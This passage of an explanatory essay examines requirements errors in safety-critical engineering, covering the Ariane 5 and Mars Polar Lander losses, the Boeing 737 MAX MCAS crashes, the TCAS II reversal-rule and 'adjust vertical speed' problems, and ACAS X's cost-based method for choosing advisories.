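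Other writers have proposed more categories. In *The Ariane Flight Failure*, the computer scientist Gérard Le Lann rejects both software specification errors and software design errors as the real causes. He blames how the project captured the requirements of the whole application and its environment, and how it designed and sized the on-board computing system. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collected the explanations he had heard from specialists. Programmers blamed the code, designers the design, requirements engineers the analysis of changing requirements, testers the testing, and project managers the management.

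According to a colleague whom Nuseibeh quotes, the people so willing to accept responsibility were researchers in each field, and practitioners were much less enthusiastic about taking the blame. Johnson and Holloway similarly worry that the well-developed research community in requirements engineering makes studies of accidents more likely to concentrate on requirements. Nuseibeh considers all five explanations valid. His own is that the developers were right to leave the variable unprotected at the time, but nobody reviewed that decision when the requirements changed.

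Ladkin is right that this was a requirements error by the definition used here, because an approved specification depended on a false claim about the environment. The objection about hindsight is also weaker than usual, because the project knew Ariane 5's trajectory and had discussed whether to include it. Prokop also judged that reasonable effort could have revealed the problem beforehand.

### Mars Polar Lander

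On 3 December 1999, Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth. Controllers expected to lose the signal then, but they never heard from the lander again. It could not send data during its descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the JPL Special Review Board nevertheless saw "little doubt" that the probable cause was software shutting down the descent engines too early. The board could not rule out other failures, and SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists loss of control and a landing surface beyond what the lander could handle among the plausible ones.

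Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement could make the sensors give a false signal for a few hundredths of a second. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two positive readings in a row, it set a flag to record that the leg had touched down, and never cleared it.

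At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The false signals had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensors passed. The software then found that the flag was still set and cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

Engineers knew about the false signals, and a system-level requirement was supposed to make them harmless. The JPL Special Review Board compared the system requirements with the software requirements that the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, had derived from them. In paraphrase, they were:

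| System requirements | Software requirements |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before atmospheric entry to keep the processor's workload constant | Read each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
| Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres (later 40 metres) above the surface | No equivalent |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that seems to have failed | When touchdown detection is enabled, mark a sensor as bad if two consecutive readings show touchdown |
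| Decide that the lander has touched down after two consecutive readings from one sensor | Do the same, using any sensor not marked as bad |

The second requirement was meant to protect against failed sensors and brief false signals, but it specified only the altitude. The software requirements derived from the system requirements omitted even that. The closest remaining clause required the software to be able to check for touchdown whether or not it could yet announce one. This allowed early readings without specifying how to handle a false one.

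The investigators thought the omission might explain why the designers had not cleared the flag at 40 metres. But the missing sentence might not have saved the lander. The software took no action on the data before 40 metres, so in one sense it followed the rule, and a programmer who read the rule that way could have written the same code. The rule would have been much harder to misread if it had mentioned the false signals from the legs.

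The requirement to start reading the sensors early also contributed. Engineers wanted to avoid sudden changes in processor workload, which had caused trouble on other missions. If the software had started reading the sensors at 40 metres, the false signals would already have ended.

### How the checks missed it

A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals. On 30 June, engineers met to review the touchdown code line by line. The engineer responsible for the sensors was absent, and the others did not know about the signals. The board suggests that the mechanical engineers may not have passed on their results in time, or that a systems engineer who heard about them may have thought the 40-metre rule had solved the problem.

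The programmers' tests were meant to verify stated requirements, so they did not cover the missing one. Testers simulated a sensor that was permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it. This gave the engineers some confidence, but it did not show how the software would respond to a brief signal.

On 4 June 1998, testers deployed the legs on the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft itself with the touchdown code running. This might have revealed the error, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of a mistake in a drawing. When technicians pushed up on the lander's feet to simulate a landing, the software did not register it. After correcting the wiring, they pushed again and got a touchdown signal, but they did not repeat the leg deployment.

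JPL had one more chance to catch the flaw after NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. It asked a team of more than 50 senior experts to work out how Mars Polar Lander's landing could fail. They correctly identified a premature touchdown signal as one possible cause. But they reviewed Lockheed Martin's account of how the software was supposed to work and how it had been tested, which left them with no concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

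Engineers found the error by accident while testing a lander planned for 2001. One of them pressed a button that simulated touchdown too early and let go when he noticed his mistake, but the engines still shut down prematurely. Adding one line of code to clear the flag fixed the error. Prokop counts that line as missing code, which makes her different answer for Ariane 5's missing check look even less consistent. Engineers also deployed the 2001 lander's legs twice at Mars-like temperatures. Both times, the false signals lasted long enough that the old code would have shut down the engines.

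### Reused software and unstated reasons

On Mars Polar Lander, a reviewer could have found the missing sentence by comparing the two sets of requirements line by line. Read alone, the software requirements looked like a short list of sensible instructions. The same comparison would not have helped on Ariane 5, because the partners had left the trajectory out of both the unit's requirements and its specification. Sommerville (2004), in *Software Engineering Case Studies*, points out that Ariane 5 also did not need the alignment function in flight, so no requirement called for it and no test covered it.

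Leveson argues that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. She thinks reused software is probably less safe than new software, because its designers made their decisions for a different system. The second claim seems too strong as a general rule. New software has its own errors, and Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the code did what its designers intended, though not that W would hold on Ariane 5.

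Leveson also accepts that changing software that works can introduce errors. In another of her cases, operators lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO for four months after modifying its command procedures. She advises analysing reused software for safety in its new setting, and removing functions the new system does not need to keep the analysis manageable.

Mars Climate Orbiter had a different kind of reuse problem. Its developers adapted ground software from an earlier mission. An equation in that software included a factor of 4.45 to convert pounds of force into newtons. Nobody had clearly labelled the factor, and the developers left it out when they inserted an equation for a new thruster. The spacecraft entered the Martian atmosphere too low.

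The developers said the specification had required metric units, which would make this a failure of verification. Leveson includes it among the accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Her classification fits better with the account of the journalist James Oberg, who claimed that JPL had never specified the units.

For both Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander, investigators wanted engineers to write down more of their assumptions. Lions recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and giving the documents that justify design decisions as much attention as the code. Leveson also wants requirements to state what software must *not* do, which she says standards and industry practice often forbid. For Mars Polar Lander, such a requirement might have prohibited the software from shutting down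 the engines because of a signal from the legs unfolding. Whoever wrote it would still have needed to know about that signal. The JPL investigators therefore recommended that the engineers responsible for a piece of equipment attend reviews of any software that interfaces with it.

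## Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard assessment that misjudged pilots

The failed assumption that mattered most on the Boeing 737 MAX was about pilots, whereas those on Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander were about velocity and sensor signals. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly.

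### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the wing's angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was already steep. If this angle exceeds the wing's limit, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, Boeing needed MCAS for two reasons. US rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training.

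MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, setting it so that the aircraft holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves a separate surface, the elevator. MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. When a sensor showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. Pilots could stop or reverse this with their electric trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

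In simplified form, the safety argument was:

- **R:** After any probable fault, a crew of ordinary skill can keep control of the aircraft.
- **S:** When the sensor reading is too high, MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down, up to a set limit each time.
- **W:** If the reading is false, the crew will notice the movement, pull back on the column and promptly trim the aircraft again.

W is an environment assumption about people, of the kind that van Lamsweerde calls an expectation.

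### The limit rises from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, it decided to use MCAS at low speeds too, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. Flight tests had shown that the stabiliser had to move further at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two activations could move it fully nose-down if nobody corrected the first.

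After the accidents, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the requirements for the MCAS software through successive revisions. Revision C covered only high speeds, revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after revision C. Boeing had reasoned that the low-speed addition needed no new assessment because high speed was the critical case.

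Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing rechecked the change. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after March 2016 and left the classification unchanged. KNKT found that Boeing had never simulated an unwanted movement of the full 2.5 degrees. Both may be true if the later session tested a smaller movement, but then it did not test the increased hazard.

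Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger limit but did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, which an FAA office of 45 oversaw. JATR found that the FAA first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review but later delegated them too.

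In March 2016, Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that the function worked in the background and that pilots could handle a malfunction with existing procedures. As a result, the FAA board that set pilot training requirements was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly judge whether pilots needed to know about it.

### Why the rules allowed a single sensor

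The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. This was acceptable because Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second of four severity levels. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and the rules did not require Boeing to trace the effects of each possible fault through the system. The next level, "hazardous", allows one failure in 10 million hours. KNKT points out that a hazardous classification generally means using two sensors.

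KNKT estimates that the sensors failed about once in a million hours, which is acceptable for a failure classed as major but not for one classed as hazardous. However, this estimate rests on a single failure in a young fleet. Across all 737s, Boeing had recorded 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off in more than 240 million hours, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack readings. That is about one in 10 million hours, right at the limit for a hazardous failure. The better argument for a second sensor is that one bad reading could start a sequence that an ordinary crew might not survive. Boeing ruled this out in its classification because of W.

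### Where the assumption came from

The NTSB lists four assumptions about pilots that Boeing took from FAA rules and guidance and used on all its models: they would readily recognise an unwanted input, could counter it with normal control movements and without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

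Boeing assumed that pilots would take four seconds to respond, one to recognise a fault and three to react. In that time MCAS would move the stabiliser just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But the guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. They were supposed to wait at least three seconds before recovering, so that the test would not be too easy. JATR observed that manufacturers seemed to treat this minimum delay as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond correctly.

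JATR found no studies to support the figures. It traced the three-second delay to an era when crews constantly watched the autopilot, citing guidance from 1968. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so nobody had to show that one second was realistic.

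Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but decided that they were no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would use trim to fully correct each activation before the next.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested the hazard by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this, and that reading had other effects in a real cockpit:

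| | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| **Stabiliser movement** | Up to 0.6 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees at a time |
| **Activations** | One | More than 20 on Lion Air, four on Ethiopian |
| **What the pilots noticed** | A turning trim wheel, a heavy column and a falling nose | The same cues, along with a continuous stall warning and airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed |

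The stall warning, which shakes the control column, may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. Boeing had separately analysed failures of the angle-of-attack sensors, but only the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. JATR found that Boeing had not updated this analysis when it added MCAS. The worst case was already catastrophic, but MCAS made a single false reading much more dangerous.

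The Lion Air captain's response shows which part of the assumption failed. He pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. KNKT considered the delay understandable, because he was reacting to the heavy column and knew nothing about MCAS. He then kept control through repeated activations by trimming against them, but did not mention this when he handed over to the first officer. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force on the column rose to 103 pounds, over the 75-pound limit in the regulations.

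MCAS did what its specification required, but the requirement was wrong even though it had been validated. The aircraft also had an ordinary verification failure. The approved design included a message telling pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered this after the MAX entered service, decided it was not a safety issue and left the correction for the next software update.

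### Between the two accidents

The first useful feedback came the night before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. After 12 activations in three minutes and 40 seconds, the captain disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches, and the crew flew on to Jakarta trimming by hand. He reported the disagreeing instruments and an automatic trim system "running to the wrong direction", but did not mention the stall warning or his use of the switches. The airline's safety department acknowledged his report at about 8:30 the next morning, about two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

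Investigators and Boeing soon found that a false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms. It told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Meanwhile, Boeing worked on new software.

In December, the FAA estimated that without a change to MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, told a hearing in 2019 that the FAA had assumed for this estimate that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds.

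The FAA still let the aircraft fly because its method compares the risk before a permanent fix with an allowed level, and the fix was expected soon. A rough calculation shows why this could look reasonable. The estimate covered an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, the estimate implies one accident per 9,600 aircraft-years, so 300 aircraft would have less than a 2% chance of a crash in six months. But at the same rate, the roughly 250 aircraft in service by October 2018, none of them for more than about 17 months, would have had less than a 4% chance of the crash that had just happened. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, but it was a reason to doubt the 99% figure.

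The FAA also had earlier evidence that written instructions might not be enough. After a Boeing 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA told crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a cabin-altitude warning sounded. JATR recounts that an FAA inspector was later aboard another 737 when the warning sounded and the crew did not put on their masks. The FAA eventually required crews to brief the procedure before the first flight of the day. JATR suggested similar briefings after fatal accidents, and recommended that the FAA cut the risk it tolerates after such an accident to 10–25% of the usual level.

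The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches after the second MCAS activation. But they had not fully trimmed the aircraft first, so they had to pull hard to stay level, and the switches had disconnected the electric trim that could have reduced the force needed. They could turn the trim wheel by hand, but this gets harder the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. The directive had mentioned that pilots could use electric trim before switching it off, but had not required it. About half a minute before impact, the recorder picked up two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the system back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March.

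### How much the crews and mechanics matter

KNKT also describes many mistakes by other people. A repair company in the United States had probably misaligned the Lion Air sensor by 21 degrees. The engineer who installed it said it had passed its test, but the photographs he gave as evidence were of a different aircraft. The first officer could not recall the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed and took about four minutes to find the checklist. Similar problems appeared in his training records.

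The dispute over the Ethiopian accident was sharper. Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022 and named MCAS as the most probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but said publicly that the report should also have cited the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage thrust, which left the aircraft flying very fast. It also wanted the report to say that the airline had not prepared its crews to follow the November directive. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB attributed it to an impact with an object, probably a bird.

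The cause of the sensor failure makes little difference to the requirements finding, since sensors do fail and the aircraft has to tolerate it. The criticism of the crews matters more. If they performed far below the standard a designer can reasonably expect, W could still have been true of ordinary pilots. But the NTSB found that the crews' responses differed from Boeing's assumptions on all three flights, including the one that landed safely. Three crews are a small sample, though the NASA experiment supports the same conclusion. Boeing had also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience with the previous 737, which was not true of the Ethiopian first officer.

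So the evidence about the crews mostly supports the finding that W was false. It does show that better training, maintenance or reporting might have prevented either accident without any change to MCAS. (NTSB's 2019 recommendations can't settle how to divide the blame, because, as NTSB stressed when it issued them, they did not analyse the pilots' actions.)

### The revised requirements

FAA (2021) lists the single sensor as the first safety issue for the redesign and the repeated commands as the second. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if the two sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column alone. The new specification still relies on pilots to pull back on the column, which the Lion Air captain did within two seconds, but it relies much less on them to trim correctly and repeatedly. The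 FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots.

Changing the certification rules took longer. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert a fault might set off when they predict how pilots will respond, and that the FAA develop methods for validating such predictions. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that ordered the FAA to review its assumptions about pilots and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. In 2024, the FAA updated its main rule on system safety, based partly on proposals an advisory group made in 2001. The new rule mostly concerns combinations of equipment failures, so it does little to establish how long a surprised pilot needs to respond.

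## Aircraft collision avoidance: from rules corrected in service to a cost function

Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS failed within the 737 MAX's first two years in service. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, also depends on crews responding correctly within seconds, and its engineers have had more than thirty years to observe how crews respond. TCAS II is the last protection against a mid-air collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. The FAA has required it since the end of 1993 on US airliners with more than 30 seats.

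### How TCAS II instructs two crews

TCAS works independently of ground controllers. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply, and estimates how long each aircraft will take to reach its closest point. When that time falls below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but never to turn.

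Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992), in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, describe how the system chooses an advisory:

1. It projects the other aircraft's path, predicts the vertical separation for a climb and for a descent, and picks whichever gives more.
2. It picks the mildest vertical speed that still gives safe separation.
3. It sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same direction. If one aircraft's TCAS has chosen a climb, the other's may not choose one too.
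4. It keeps checking. If the other aircraft moves in a way that defeats the advisory, TCAS can demand a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction.

The specification is therefore a set of rules for issuing advisories, and the most important environment assumption is that pilots follow them. The requirement is harder to state. Leveson and colleagues point out that "no near misses" cannot be a requirement, because no system could achieve it. It is a goal that conflicts with others, such as sounding few unnecessary alarms and keeping aircraft close to the paths controllers have assigned. The sensitivity level in TCAS controls the size of the protected space around the aircraft, and a higher level gives more protection but also more needless alerts.

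### Requirements that pilots could read

In 1990, TCAS II had no written requirements. Its highest-level description was about 300 pages of pseudocode, written in 1983 and extensively revised six times. This made the system hard for the FAA to certify. A committee from industry and government started writing requirements in English, while Leveson's group, then at the University of California, Irvine, tried writing a formal specification as a research project. The committee eventually adopted the group's version and abandoned its own.

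The group's language, RSML, treats TCAS as a machine that moves between named states. For example, it can class another aircraft as a threat, a potential threat, proximate traffic or other traffic. For each move, the specification gives the conditions that must hold. The group first wrote these conditions in formal logic, which seemed natural to them, but their reviewers found the formulas unreadable and asked for something else. (While rewriting them, the group also found mistakes in its own formulas.) They settled on tables. This one, in simplified form, gives the conditions for downgrading a threat all the way to "other traffic":

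| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is reporting its altitude | F | F | F | · |
| Its bearing is valid | F | · | T | · |
| Its range is valid | · | F | T | · |
| It qualifies as a potential threat or proximate traffic | · | · | F | · |
| It is airborne | · | · | · | F |

T means true, F means false and a dot means the condition doesn't matter. TCAS makes the change if every entry in at least one column holds. Column 4, for instance, covers an aircraft that has landed.

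The reviewers included pilots, airline representatives, equipment makers and FAA staff, and most were not software engineers. After a ten-minute tutorial, they quickly found errors in the group's first version. The dots helped too, because an expert who had to agree that a condition didn't matter sometimes realised that it did. This is good evidence that stakeholders can check a formal document if the notation is designed for them, but weaker evidence that the review made TCAS safer, since the paper gives no count of the errors, and the ones it mentions were the group's own mistakes in describing an existing system.

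The group could not recover the designers' reasons. The pseudocode showed what TCAS did, but not always whether a feature was a requirement or an accident of programming. The people responsible for the system were trying to reconstruct old decisions from memos and memory. Because the new specification had to match equipment already in service, the group had to complicate a simpler model to reproduce what it considered errors or poor decisions in the pseudocode.

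Computers could check the formal version for contradictions. In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998) translated part of a 1993 draft for use with a model checker, a program that searches for states that break a given rule. One rule prohibited instructions to descend faster when the aircraft was below 1,450 feet. The draft broke it because someone had typed "greater than" instead of "less than or equal to", an error the researchers had already noticed while translating. The other main finding, which was less obvious, was that the cockpit display could announce "Climb" while still showing a target of at least 1,500 feet per minute downwards. This could happen if TCAS advised a descent, then a faster descent, and then a climb.

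Chan and colleagues saw only preliminary versions, so these faults may never have reached an aircraft. The search also depended on somebody thinking of the rule to check. A model checker can show that "Climb" and a descending target contradict each other, but it can't detect that a consistent rule is a bad idea.

### The rule for reversing an advisory

Version 7 of TCAS II, which Europe introduced in 2000, contained a rule of this kind. One of its more than 300 changes let TCAS reverse an advisory during an encounter between two TCAS-equipped aircraft, in case one pilot ignored the instructions or did the opposite. The designers therefore did not assume that every crew would comply. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Chludzinski (1999) tested the new version on about two million simulated encounters, and her first aim was to study the reversal logic.

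The designers limited reversals because reversing on the basis of a slightly wrong altitude could cause a collision. They allowed only one per encounter, and none while the two aircraft were at nearly the same height. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from Europe's air navigation organisation, gives the limit as 100 feet. But if one crew obeys an instruction to descend while the other ignores an instruction to climb and descends too, the aircraft can stay within 100 feet of each other all the way down, and the rule then prevents the reversal they need.

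EUROCONTROL's researchers predicted this problem from simulations early in 2000. It occurred near Yaizu, Japan, on 31 January 2001. A controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant a DC-10. The 747's TCAS advised a climb, but its captain followed the controller. The DC-10's crew also descended, as their own TCAS advised. The aircraft narrowly missed each other after a violent last-second manoeuvre that injured about 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft.

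The second case was a collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 were both flying at 36,000 feet on converging paths. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) reconstructs the sequence. A controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. As it began to do so, its TCAS advised a climb, and the Boeing's TCAS advised a descent. The Boeing's crew followed that advisory and a later one to descend faster. The controller had received no acknowledgement, so he repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew also descended faster, despite an advisory to increase their climb. Neither TCAS reversed its advisory, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

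A reversal would have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, which it was already doing. EUROCONTROL counts the missing reversal as a contributing factor, which seems right. The German investigators identified the immediate causes as the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow him against their TCAS, and they criticised contradictory rules about whether to obey the controller or TCAS. The equipment on both aircraft worked as specified. The reversal rule was a requirement that had been validated but was wrong. Most of the errors that Lutz and Mikulski found in spacecraft were omissions, but here the designers had thought of the right hazard and written the wrong condition.

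### "Adjust vertical speed"

The other error was in the wording of a spoken message. Many advisories tell a crew only to climb or descend more slowly, typically because the aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet above or below another one. EUROCONTROL found that these made up two thirds of all advisories in European airspace. Before version 7, the message was "Reduce climb, reduce climb" or "Reduce descent, reduce descent". Some pilots heard only the word "climb" or "descend" and climbed or descended faster.

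Version 7 replaced both messages with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". This removed the misleading words but also the direction of the adjustment. The correct response was always to reduce vertical speed, to a limit of 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute that the pilot had to read from an instrument. By 2003, European analysts had identified cases in which crews adjusted their vertical speed the wrong way and flew towards the other aircraft.

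So the second wording, introduced to correct the first, was also a requirements error. Both wordings depended on an assumption about what a startled pilot would hear and do, and both failed in ordinary use. A reviewer reading "adjust vertical speed" at a desk, with the display and the correct answer in view, would have had little reason to object.

### Finding the events and estimating the risk

Pilot reports were not enough to show how common the reversal problem was. Between 2001 and 2005, European monitoring found eight more events, and according to EUROCONTROL, the aircraft in each one avoided a collision only by chance. Analysts identified these events only after they started searching for that particular pattern. The search was possible because an aircraft's TCAS can transmit the details of an advisory to radar stations on the ground, so analysts have data even when a crew files no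 report or does not understand what went wrong.

EUROCONTROL estimated the collision risk by multiplying the frequency of each type of event per flight hour by the probability that such an event ends in a collision. A 2008 study put the combined risk from the two errors at 2.7 collisions per 100 million flight hours, or one in European airspace every three years. The 2010 report added British and French recordings from 2009, found two events of each type in 3.4 million flight hours, and revised the estimate to one collision every seven and a half years. The tolerable rate for a catastrophe caused by equipment was about a tenth of the revised rate.

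These estimates are rough. If analysts observe two events, the true average for that amount of flying could plausibly be between about 0.25 and 7 events, and the probability that an event ends in a collision is also uncertain. Europe had one such collision, Überlingen, in the first decade of version 7, which fits the later estimate a little better than the earlier one but could easily have happened under either. The imprecision hardly mattered for the decision, because even if the revised figure were five times too high, the risk would still have been about twice the tolerable rate.

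### Testing the corrections

European specialists proposed a new reversal rule in 2004. It relaxed the conditions for a reversal when two aircraft were close in height and moving in the same direction, and it let TCAS account for whether its own aircraft was moving against its advisory. A second proposal replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" and reduced the four possible speed limits to one, level flight.

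Both changes needed testing, since a rule that helps in one kind of encounter can do harm in another. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, compared the old and new versions on about 8.4 million simulated encounters. The FAA had derived them from tracks recorded in US airspace, then extended the range of speeds and timed the manoeuvres to be as awkward as possible for TCAS. She counted a near-collision whenever the aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically at their closest point:

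| Type of encounter | Near-collisions that the new version avoided | Near-collisions that it added |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

These counts come from a stress test, so they don't measure how often such encounters would occur in real traffic. The engineers accepted a trade-off in which the new rule protects pilots from others who disobey instructions but makes encounters slightly less safe when both pilots follow them. Chludzinski examined the 23 new failures and found that most involved an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute, and that 21 involved an unusual combination of equipment. She judged them undesirable but no cause for alarm. The "Level off" change solved 60 of the encounters she attributed to it and caused 17 new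 failures.

The tests also changed the design. An early version of the reversal proposal included extra code for a problem that had appeared only in simulations. Lincoln Laboratory found that this code made things worse when both pilots complied, and the designers withdrew it to avoid delaying the rest of the proposal.

An online summary, also called *TCAS II version 7.1*, dates the agreement on the final standard to March 2008. Aircraft still had to be refitted, and European law gave operators of existing aircraft until 1 December 2015:

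| Date | Event | Years since the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000 | Simulations predict the reversal problem | 0 |
| January 2001 | Near miss at Yaizu | 1 |
| July 2002 | Collision at Überlingen | About 2½ |
| 2004 | Specialists propose the new reversal rule | 4 |
| 2008 | US and European bodies approve version 7.1 | 8 |
| December 2015 | Version 7.1 becomes mandatory on existing aircraft in Europe | Almost 16 |
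| January 2017 | Worldwide deadline of the International Civil Aviation Organization | Almost 17 |

The European deadline came more than 13 years after Überlingen and about 12 years after the discovery of the "adjust" problem. Operational feedback worked well here as a way of finding and correcting requirements errors. Analysts predicted one error before it hurt anyone, searched for and found more cases, measured the risk and tested the remedy for side effects. But airlines flew with a known fault for most of that time. Part of the delay was institutional. Chludzinski credits two colleagues, Ann Drumm and Steven George, with persuading the US standards body RTCA to reconvene its TCAS committee.

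### ACAS X: computing the advisories

Version 7.1 corrected the rules, but the system was still a large collection of rules that had grown over decades, and any change could have effects elsewhere. The FAA sponsored a different approach for the successor system, ACAS X. Engineers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out in advance the best advisory for every situation.

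The method is called a Markov decision process. A *state*, *s*, describes the encounter at one moment: the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time left until they are closest, and the current advisory. An *action*, *a*, is an advisory or silence. The model gives a probability, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), that the encounter will be in state *s′* a moment later. The cost function, *c*(*s*, *a*), assigns a large cost to a near-collision and smaller ones to alerting the crew, strengthening an advisory or reversing it. The computer then calculates the expected total cost of each action:

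Q(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min Q(*s′*, *a′*)

The sum covers every possible next state, and the minimum covers every action *a′* available in that state. The cost of an advisory is therefore its immediate cost plus the average future cost of the encounter, assuming the system always takes the lowest-cost action from then on. The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known, and works backwards. The aircraft carries the results in a table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories plus "clear of conflict", and describes how the system interpolates between the table's entries, applies further heuristics and picks the action with the best score.

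An example with invented numbers shows how the costs affect the system's behaviour. Suppose the cost function assigns a cost of 10,000 to a near-collision and 50 to an alert. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours. There is an 80% chance that it will level off safely below you and a 20% chance that it will keep climbing. If it keeps climbing and nobody acts, the risk of a near-collision is 5%. An immediate alert cuts the overall risk to 0.2%. The system could instead wait five seconds and alert you only if the other aircraft is still climbing, but the later alert would leave a 2% risk in that case.

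| Choice | Expected cost of alerts | Expected cost of near-collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 1% × 10,000 = 100 | 100 |
| Alert now | 50 | 0.2% × 10,000 = 20 | 70 |
| Wait, then alert if necessary | 20% × 50 = 10 | 20% × 2% × 10,000 = 40 | 50 |

The system waits, which doubles the risk of a near-collision compared with alerting now but avoids four alerts out of five. If a near-collision cost 20,000, waiting and alerting now would tie at 90, and at any higher cost the system would alert immediately. The choice depends only on the ratio between the two costs, so halving the cost of an alert has the same effect as doubling the cost of a near-collision.

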